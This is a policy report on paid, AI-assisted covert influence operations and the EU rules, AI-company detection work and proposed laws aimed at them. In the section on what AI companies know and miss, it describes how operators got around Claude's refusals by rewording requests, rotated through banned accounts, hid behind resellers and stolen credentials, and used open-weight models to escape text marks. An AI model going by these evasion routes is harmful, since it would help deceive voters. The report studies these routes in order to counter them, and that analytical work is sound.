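In the EU, the largest platforms have a legal duty to deal with manipulation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms of all sizes, but it sets stricter rules for those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026). The European Commission supervises these platforms itself.

At least once a year, they must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including the risk that someone will use fake accounts or bots to manipulate the service. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit, keep a public archive of advertisements and give vetted researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

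The DSA sets no numerical limit on fake accounts. A platform that overlooked BlackCore's avatars has not broken the law if its defences were reasonable overall, so the Commission has to prove a fault in those defences as a whole. The duties apply only to the platform. If country E in the five-country example is an EU member, the Commission can fine the platform without country B's help, but it has no power over the firm under the DSA.

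### Has anyone enforced it against fake accounts?

The Commission does not appear to have ruled yet on a network of fake accounts meant to influence the public. It has come closest in its main cases against social platforms.

| Platform | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| X | Paid blue ticks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million in December 2025 |
| X | Illegal content and information manipulation | Opened in December 2023, still open at the time of the fine |
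| TikTok | Election risks in Romania, including coordinated manipulation | Opened in December 2024, still open in January 2026 |
| TikTok | A feed that draws users into "rabbit holes" | Preliminary finding in November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding in December 2026 |

The fine on X is somewhat relevant to avatars, because anyone could buy the blue tick that once showed X had checked an account holder's identity. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X had 60 working days to explain how it would stop the deceptive use of the ticks. The part of the investigation that deals directly with information manipulation continued separately.

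The TikTok case is the better test. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election on 6 December 2024, partly because of intelligence findings about Russian influence operations. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok eleven days later. Its concerns included the coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommendations, according to The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes two speeds of enforcement, a slow analysis of systemic risks and a scramble to respond to a crisis. The scramble had some effect, as TikTok took steps to detect and label political accounts better, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*. But Romania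 voted again in May 2025, and eight months later the Commission was still investigating TikTok over the first vote.

In the newest case, on 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to adapt its defences to fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the advertisements it shows, for instance by verifying advertisers. That would also make it harder for an influence firm to buy advertising under a false name, but it would not affect fake accounts that only comment. The proceedings, which date from April 2024, originally also covered disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but the December findings do not address them.

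Outsiders learn little from these investigations. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission presumes its evidence should stay confidential. The full decision against X became public only because a US House committee released it. Even if the Commission had records that could help identify an influence firm, journalists and candidates would be unlikely to see them.

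### Who may pay for a political advertisement?

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and leads to a notice with details such as the amount paid and the election concerned. Online, advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their separate, explicit consent, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinions.

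A stricter rule applies in the three months before an election or referendum. During that time, companies may sell political advertising services for the vote only to sponsors in one of these groups:

- EU citizens;
- foreigners who live permanently in the EU and have the right to vote in that election;
- organisations established in the EU that no one from outside it ultimately owns or controls.

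The ministry in A therefore can't buy advertisements in E just before the vote, and the firm in B can't buy them on its behalf. This ban improves on a foreign-agent register because it also covers private foreign clients and doesn't require proof of a link to a state. But the seller relies largely on the sponsor's own declaration, so a client who sets up a company in E under a local person's name may well get through.

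For the French municipal elections, the three months began in mid-December 2025. During that period, BlackCore's suspected operation paid a press-release service to place an article about L'Alternative 2026. Investigators have not established who the client was. If the client was foreign and the article counts as political advertising, which seems likely given its list of candidates, the purchase was illegal.

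### Did Meta and Google push buyers towards fake accounts?

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Both said the EU's new rules on political advertising were too uncertain or too difficult to apply, and both stopped before the rules took full effect. Meta's ban includes advertisements about social issues. Politicians and avatars can still post on Meta's services without paying.

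On paper, the regulation may also cover avatars. Its definition of political advertising includes messages spread "by any means", normally for payment, to influence a vote. A firm that charges a client for posting as invented voters is probably selling political advertising and should label every post. But nobody pays the platform to carry those posts, so it has no advertising publisher's duty to identify the sponsor, and the authorities in E have to find the firm in B themselves.

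Some buyers may have switched to fake accounts, since these are cheap and the two largest networks no longer carry political advertising, but there is no good evidence yet that many have. The French operation took place about five months after Meta's ban and relied heavily on fake comments and shares, but its avatars had begun joining French groups in September 2025, before the ban started. Archimedes and STOIC used fake accounts when political advertising was still available to them.

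Fake accounts are also a poor substitute for advertising because their comments may reach nobody, whereas an advertiser pays to reach a chosen audience. Distribution was already the main obstacle for operators who used AI, as Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said in 2024 in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia China and Israel*. The advertising ban removes one of the few dependable ways to overcome that obstacle, provided that Meta and Google recognise political advertisements. There is reason to doubt that they will, because while the Social Design Agency was under EU sanctions, Facebook ran thousands of political advertisements that researchers linked to it.

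Paid influencers already have an audience, so they may gain more from the ban than avatar networks do. The regulation covers influencers when they take money for a political message, but the payment doesn't pass through the platform.

The ban also hurts honest campaigns. A candidate facing a smear can no longer buy Facebook advertisements to answer it. Paid advertisements also used to leave a public record naming whoever had paid, though the name was sometimes false, and a network of avatars leaves no such record.

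### What AI companies know about their customers

AI companies set their own rules on political work. OpenAI forbids political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference. Anthropic had a similar rule until September 2025, when it began to allow ordinary campaign material while still forbidding deception and the targeting of voters. Google bans impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes. The same work by an openly run political consultancy could therefore comply with Anthropic's rules but break OpenAI's.

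| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Investigators trace clusters of accounts | Automated detection, investigators and outside tips | Automated classifiers and threat investigators |
| Response | Bans accounts, informs authorities | Bans accounts and the organisation behind them, shares technical details | Disables accounts, builds protections into the model |
| Public reports | Collections of cases, and since August 2026 reports on single campaigns | Long reports at irregular intervals | Regular reports, mostly about hacking |
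| Influence firms it has named | STOIC in 2024 | LKM Company and BBS Bilisim in 2026 | Haixun and other Chinese public relations firms in 2024, for fake news sites |

Google describes its measures against misuse of Gemini only in general terms, as classifiers, protections inside the model and the closure of malicious accounts. The summaries of two Google Threat Intelligence Group reports, both titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), concentrate on hacking. Viginum, not Google, publicly linked Gemini to the French operation.

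AI companies have a major advantage over social platforms because they can see an operation before it has published anything, and they also see the instructions. Anthropic found three groups of Iranian operators who hid their locations with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social platforms and had it polish work reports that discussed their own security. An investigator in E would normally need a leak or an informant to get such documents.

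Such records let Anthropic name two commercial suppliers in September 2026. It traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake commenting accounts on X promoted the sites, but few real people responded. The second supplier, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri of Istanbul, sold an election-manipulation system that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Its dashboard let users choose how many artificial views a politician's account received.

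Anthropic could not confirm who had paid LKM. Hundreds of the articles were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and mostly supported its government's position, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work. But LKM's home state is France, so French investigators could question the company without waiting for Israel or anyone else.

A model can also refuse a request, but persistent operators often find another way to ask. When Claude identified one of BBS's fabricated dossiers as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. The operator who wrote radio stories in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to stories with anonymous sources. That refusal may have protected the people concerned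 even though the operation continued.

### What they miss

Customers return after a ban or move to a competitor. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news for a political party's supporters, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind it to try again. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how the Russian operation behind Newstop Africa came back a year after OpenAI first exposed it and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI linked another operation, which Anthropic exposed in 2025, to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z" and that had evidently stayed in business after the ban. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published its report, which is a good argument for publishing details even when the accounts are already gone.

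Resellers hide the real customer from AI companies. Anthropic found operators who reached Claude through third-party services that masked their internet addresses. Other operators use stolen credentials. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) mentions that Microsoft sued ten members of a foreign group it accused of bypassing the protections on its AI service.

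Some operators don't need American models. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, concludes that actors linked to China can already use Chinese AI for operational support, data gathering and messages tailored to individuals, while those linked to Russia depend more on tools from the open market. Bans by American companies should therefore inconvenience Russian contractors more than Chinese ones, although both can get round the bans by using open-weight models.

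Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation once the material is published, and relies on public research and other companies' data to learn what happened. Social platforms can see the posts and their audience, but not the prompts. Tracing an operation from its instructions to its effects therefore depends on the companies sharing data voluntarily.

### Labels under the AI Act

The labelling rules in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are meant to make AI-generated material recognisable wherever it comes from. Companies that make generative AI must mark its text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as AI-generated, though an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs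 the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act applies to users outside the EU if people inside it receive the output, so it covers the firm in B. But a firm that hides its client is unlikely to label its posts, and one with a registered news site could claim that an editor had checked them. Kunst and colleagues argue that the law is also hard to apply to real supporters who post AI-written messages, because a person has approved each one. In any case, a supporter who posts in a private capacity has no duty to disclose the use of AI.

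Machine-readable marks are more promising, since the firm doesn't have to cooperate. Google already puts an invisible watermark in images from Gemini. A platform that checked for such marks could notice that hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts had AI-generated faces. Marks in text are much weaker because another model can reword the text, and anyone running an open-weight model can often turn the marking off.

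Even a perfect AI label would not reveal the main deception, which is that the commenter does not exist. If a comment from an invented voter in Lyon were labelled "AI-generated", readers might conclude that a real voter in Lyon had used a chatbot.

### Private companies decide alone

The companies that make these decisions face little outside oversight. Large platforms in the EU have to justify their defences to the Commission, but no comparable law clearly requires an AI company to look for influence firms among its customers, or to tell the public when it finds one. An AI company can also ban a customer on evidence that no court has tested. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, which is sensible for a security report, but outsiders cannot tell how many other firms it found.

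In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that its main safety framework tracks, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations. Anthropic relaxed its ban on campaign material that September. Neither change allowed covert influence work, but the companies needed no one's permission to make them. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models puts some pressure on developers in the other direction by listing harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but signing is voluntary, and assessing a model is a different task from investigating its customers.

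Reporting has become less regular at some companies. Meta published threat reports roughly every quarter in 2023 and 2024, but its August 2026 report is labelled as a half-year report. Anthropic published three reports in 2025 and then none until September 2026, so a firm it banned in December 2025 could have gone unnamed for nine months, long enough to finish several election campaigns under the same name. OpenAI has moved the other way, publishing separate reports on Russian and Iranian campaigns in August and October 2026.

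Less is known about staffing. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain and rely more on AI, but moderators do different work from the people who investigate covert networks. The AI companies do not appear to publish how many investigators they employ. The closure of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025 may matter as much as staffing cuts at the companies, because the task force used to pass information about foreign operations to platforms. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a small research project that no company or government is obliged to keep running.

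## Which new rules could close the gaps?

Platforms and AI companies mostly act voluntarily, and existing laws seldom reach the client or a firm abroad. Several proposals would put legal duties on the people those laws miss. Few were written for influence firms, and most borrow from the regulation of spyware, election finance or cybercrime.

| Proposal | Who proposes it, or the nearest model | Gap it addresses |
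|---|---|---|
| Licences from the firm's home state | Export controls on spyware | The home state has no law against deceiving voters abroad |
| Liability for clients, disclosure of subcontractors | Kunst and colleagues, for campaign apps | Clients have no duties, and middlemen hide them |
| Identity checks by AI companies and account sellers | A US draft rule for cloud companies | Suppliers don't know who their customers are |
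| Sponsor labels that chatbots must repeat | The EU's machine-readable marks for AI content | Labels disappear before they reach the reader |
| Treatment as organised crime | Gouliev | Police treat the suppliers as a minor problem |
| Shared evidence and joint attribution | Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir | Each target state sees only its own part |

### What happened when governments regulated spyware

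The trade in AI-enabled influence services most closely resembles the trade in commercial spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone. Private firms, many of the best-known of them Israeli, sell spyware across borders to clients who prefer to stay hidden. Governments began to act against the spyware trade several years ago, so it is possible to judge how well their measures have worked.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. American companies now need permission to supply them. The Record reported that Israel, which licenses spyware exports, then cut the list of countries where its firms could freely sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. According to Calcalist's *Is Israeli spyware a dying sector?*, 18 Israeli companies applied to market such products abroad in 2021 and six in 2022.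 QuaDream, which sold mainly to Arab and African countries, could not get new permits and shrank from about 70 employees to 35. It closed in April 2023, a week after Microsoft and the Citizen Lab exposed its work. Industry insiders disagreed about how much the export limits mattered, since some of the smaller firms that closed had never done well.

Part of the trade moved beyond the reach of Israel's export agency when companies founded by Israelis hired Israeli researchers in Cyprus and Greece. The United States later sanctioned one of these companies, Intellexa. Activity by its Predator spyware fell after the sanctions and then rose again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Vendors' Nebulous Ecosystem Helps Them Evade Sanctions*. The number of American investors backing spyware companies rose from 11 in 2023 to 31 in 2024, The Record reported.

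NSO also survived. It spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbying between 2020 and 2024, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). It has also been passing into American ownership, which could make the listing redundant because the list covers only foreign companies.

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, relies on voluntary commitments. Twenty-seven countries have signed its code for states. In November 2026 the Process added guidelines that ask companies to vet their customers and to stop selling when serious misuse is a credible risk. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 43 countries attended the conference and 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Campaigners had wanted compulsory "kill switches"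 (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

A Ukrainian study found hardly any evidence that the code's signatories had changed how they handle intrusion tools, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*. Israel and India do not take part in the process, and some critics think it does harm. In Panagiotopoulos's *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (2026), the legal scholar Fionnuala Ní Aoláin argues that it encourages governments to accept spyware as normal.

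Pressure on the home state therefore seems to have achieved more than the voluntary code. People in the Israeli industry overwhelmingly believed that their government had tightened its rules because of pressure from Washington. Influence firms are harder to pressure, though. Spyware depends on undiscovered flaws in phone software and on specialists who can earn up to a million dollars a year abroad. An influence firm needs accounts, a language model and a few people who understand the target country's politics, all of which it can find almost anywhere.

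Breaking into a phone without authority is a crime in most countries, but political persuasion is mostly lawful and, in democracies, protected. A rule for influence firms therefore has to target deception specifically.

### Licences from the home state

No government appears to have proposed an export licence specifically for influence firms. Israel might not need a new statute, because its law already requires a licence to export intelligence services, though its Defence Ministry never thought this made it responsible for Psy-Group. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) advises governments on using export controls against intrusion tools. These controls usually describe an item by its technical features. A false persona has none, so a licence for influence firms would have to cover a service, such as running false personas for a paying client to influence a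 foreign public.

In the five-country example, a licensing rule would require the firm in B to name the ministry in A before starting work. B would then have a record of the client's identity, which is what investigators in E most need. But B could hardly stay on good terms with E if it approved a plan to deceive E's voters, so a ban makes more sense than a licence. If B made it a crime to deceive foreign voters for pay, its police could pursue the firm without knowing who the client was, and B's law would contain the matching offence that E needs for an extradition request.

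Such a ban would have given Israel a clear basis for its own case against BlackCore, using the technical evidence that Viginum had published. But Israel would still have had to be willing to bring the case. A firm's home state may itself be a client, as Israel reportedly was in STOIC's case, and the Chinese firms that Ohlberg studied largely serve the party-state. Even a working licensing office follows its government's foreign policy. Israel, for example, approved sales of NSO's Pegasus spyware to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, among others.

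A covert firm would probably respond by moving. Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them*, list changing company identities and "strategic jurisdiction hopping" among the features of the spyware market. The Atlantic Council, the think tank that published the study, wants governments to make it harder for vendors to leave a jurisdiction and to review every change of ownership. Those remedies require a registered company, and BlackCore does not appear to be one. A ban that applied to B's citizens wherever they worked would be more effective against a firm that dissolves and re-forms, because it would still cover the staff.

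Clock Tower X is an American company addressing Americans, so it exports nothing. A US law requiring a licence for all foreign-funded persuasion would cover it, but courts would almost certainly reject such a law because it would require the government's permission to publish.

### Making the client liable

FARA asks nothing of the foreign client, and most of the newer registers ignore clients with no link to a state. Kunst and colleagues would extend election finance law instead. Their target is the app that sends AI-written posts to real supporters, and they would make its operator register as a political committee and disclose its funding if it met three conditions:

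- it writes or selects the content that users post;
- it directs the timing and targeting centrally;
- a political actor pays it.

The test adapts American rules on outside spending coordinated with a campaign. Kunst and colleagues think US states could adopt it soonest, because it regulates money and organisation, not individual users. Paid avatar networks would meet the same three conditions, but a covert firm would ignore this register as it would any other.

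A law could go further and make it an offence to pay for fake personas in an election, whoever the client is. This would cover the domestic parties and private companies that foreign-agent laws miss. Britain's Bribery Act offers a model for dealing with clients who claim ignorance. It makes a company liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar rule, a party whose consultant hired BlackCore would have to show that it had checked what the consultant was buying.

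The ministry in A would still have immunity. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir cite a Reuters investigation of a company in the Philippines that ran an influence operation for the Chinese embassy there. Philippine prosecutors could question the company under such a law, but diplomatic immunity would protect the embassy's staff.

Client liability would not have identified BlackCore's client in France, though it might have deterred one who lived or had assets there. Other clients would add a middleman, as spyware buyers do. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) reports, from interviews with people in the spyware trade, that a product can pass through several brokers on its way to the buyer. Resellers also rebrand products and often work from countries with weak rules. Every firm in an influence contract would therefore have to disclose who hired it and whom it hired, as the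 EU's draft directive partly requires.

A rule requiring firms to disclose their subcontractors would add the most to the public record on Clock Tower X. The firm's June 2026 agreement gives little detail about what the money buys, but a list of subcontractors would show which publishers, software companies and influencers received it. The firm could avoid naming them by routing all payments through one advertising agency, so subcontractors would have to disclose their own subcontractors too. The rule would also need a minimum payment threshold, or a student who designed one logo would be publicly listed as working for a foreign government.

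Governments could impose some of these rules through their own purchasing. Starks reports that Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants binding conditions in public contracts for spyware. A similar condition could exclude any communications agency that also sells fake accounts. It would matter most to firms that combine covert work with respectable contracts.

### Who is buying the accounts?

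In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The draft was about hacking and the training of powerful AI models, but the same duty could apply to companies that rent out language models. In the five-country example, the AI company in C would then have a verified name for the firm in B but would still know nothing about the ministry.

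Evasion is already a business. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir describe operators who buy stolen identity documents, generate false ones with AI, or pay with a stranger's credit card for a commission. They cite a Microsoft finding that use of AI-generated identity documents rose 195% between 2024 and 2025. Operators can also get genuine papers through a front company. In one case, more than 11,000 Chinese companies registered at one Cardiff man's address, and he found out when their tax bills arrived.

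Account sellers are even less likely to check anyone, because their business already breaks the platforms' rules. The SIM cards they depend on are easier to regulate. BlackCore claimed to control 1,600 avatars. At the average prices that Dek and colleagues recorded in 2025, verifying that many accounts would cost $160 with British numbers and about $7,900 with Japanese ones. Strict SIM rules appear to explain part of the difference. But even the higher figure is small compared with a contract worth hundreds of thousands, and on Facebook the firm could use British numbers anyway.

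In the BlackCore case, an identity check might have revealed the freelancer or employee who used Gemini, which would at least have given French investigators someone to question. Clock Tower X has already told the government who it is, so an identity check would add nothing.

Identity checks cannot cover open-weight models, because there is no customer to identify. They also harm people with good reasons to hide. A dissident who must show a passport to buy a SIM card or use a chatbot has to trust everyone who can obtain the record, including the government. A threshold would reduce this harm by letting someone who asks a model to draft one letter stay anonymous, while still identifying a customer who sends it instructions for a hundred personas.

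### A label that survives the chatbot

In the Clock Tower X case, the gap in disclosure is between the page and the reader. A rule to close it would require the agent to put the client's name in the page's code in a standard format, and require any chatbot that relied on the page to show that name beside its answer. The Drop Site News tests suggest that the second requirement is technically feasible. Arroyo and colleagues recommend digital signatures for online content, which let software check who published something and whether anyone has altered it. A signed label would be harder to remove or forge.

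The AI company in C could carry out the second duty without investigating anyone. But the rule works only if the agent is honest, and the firm in B does not intend to name the ministry. The rule would not have affected BlackCore's websites. A registered firm could also weaken it by paying independent sites to write their own versions of its material. If the law did not treat those sites as agents, they would carry no label, and a chatbot might be more likely to use them.

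American AI companies could object that the government would be forcing them to speak. Courts have upheld some rules that require factual statements in advertising, but a chatbot's answer to a political question is not an advertisement, so the outcome is uncertain. The European Union could probably impose the duty more easily.

Misuse by governments is a greater worry. Russian law already makes media attach the "foreign agent" label when they quote people or organisations on the state's list. If chatbots had to repeat every government's labels, Moscow could demand that they label exiled journalists the same way. A safer rule would require chatbots to repeat only a plain statement of who paid for the page, not labels that a government imposes on its critics.

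### Can police treat it as organised crime?

Gouliev argues that disinformation for hire has become a criminal service and a major threat to internal security. Treating it as organised crime could let countries use the UN convention against organised crime, under which nearly every country has agreed to help others with evidence and extradition. The convention covers groups of three or more people who act together for profit to commit crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

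Many of the relevant offences, including France's bans on false election news and identity theft, are too minor to qualify. France's offence of dealings with a foreign power and Britain's foreign interference offence would meet the threshold, but B could still refuse to help if it had no matching crime. The three-person requirement may also become a problem, since AI lets one person do the work alone, as in Kenya.

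Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir propose targeting the suppliers instead of the campaigns. In the example, the suppliers are the account sellers in D. Much of what these suppliers do is already illegal, so police can act without judging anyone's political speech. In January 2026 Google and its partners disrupted IPIDEA, a service that routed customers' traffic through other people's internet connections. Google says this removed millions of devices from IPIDEA's network. Police forces that care little about foreign elections may still want to close such a service because fraudsters use it.

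Those fraudsters also sustain the market. Influence firms are a small share of its customers, so new sellers will appear even if every influence firm stops buying. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir therefore suggest making the market unreliable. Police could, for example, tamper with sellers' stocks of accounts or compromise the escrow services that hold a buyer's money until delivery. This would hurt newcomers more than established firms that know their suppliers. It also risks harming innocent people, because a criminal service may share a server with ordinary businesses.

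BlackCore might have lost some of its old X accounts to such a campaign and paid more to replace them. Clock Tower X would be unaffected, as it should be. Organised-crime laws often allow phone-tapping and the seizure of assets, and a government that could apply them to "disinformation" in general could use those powers against an opposition party's consultants. The law would have to name the underlying crimes, such as hacking or the sale of stolen accounts, and exclude false or hostile opinions.

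### Pooling what the target states know

States targeted by influence operations do not reliably share what they know. Scottish ministers, for example, apparently first learned of the BlackCore allegations from the media. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir propose joint task forces of police, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries that would work with their counterparts abroad, Interpol and technology companies. They prefer coalitions of willing states to the United Nations, where the sponsors of these operations can block action. Arroyo and colleagues also think that state sponsorship hinders common international standards, so countries must rely on sharing intelligence instead.

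Most of this needs no new offence. If the firm in B ran campaigns in three countries like E, investigators in those countries could compare server addresses and avatars within days. In BlackCore's case, Britain could have received the evidence about the Scottish accounts while they were still posting. A firm would probably respond by using separate accounts and servers for each contract, which would raise its costs by removing one of the savings of serving many clients.

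Outside researchers could also help if they had the data. In October 2025, the EU opened a portal where vetted researchers can request non-public records from platforms. Kunst and colleagues warn that platforms have delayed or refused earlier requests for public data, and that the new rules do not explicitly cover posting times or the links between accounts. Viginum relied on this kind of information to connect BlackCore's avatars.

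Pooled evidence would still come mostly from the target states, so it would seldom name the client. Some target states should not receive it. Angola's government, for example, was very probably BlackCore's client there, and a file on the firm's methods could help it avoid exposure next time. Joint attribution also has to wait for the most reluctant member, which could well be Britain, which has refused to release its BlackCore files. A coalition would do better to let members publish the technical evidence separately when they can't agree on whom to blame.

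The main benefit would be leverage over B. France has waited since June for Israel's help, and a joint request from several allies would be harder to ignore. Ben-Am and Michlin-Shapir suggest democracies could withdraw visa privileges or suspend economic cooperation when a government shelters cybercriminals. The spyware case suggests such threats can work when the home state values the relationship, though they would have little effect on Russia or China.

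The coalition could also put the firm on a trade blacklist. Techdirt reported that American lawmakers asked the Commerce Department in September 2026 to list Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company. Like influence firms, Appin sells a service, so the request could set a useful precedent. Listing BlackCore would be harder, because governments would first have to identify the people or companies behind the name.
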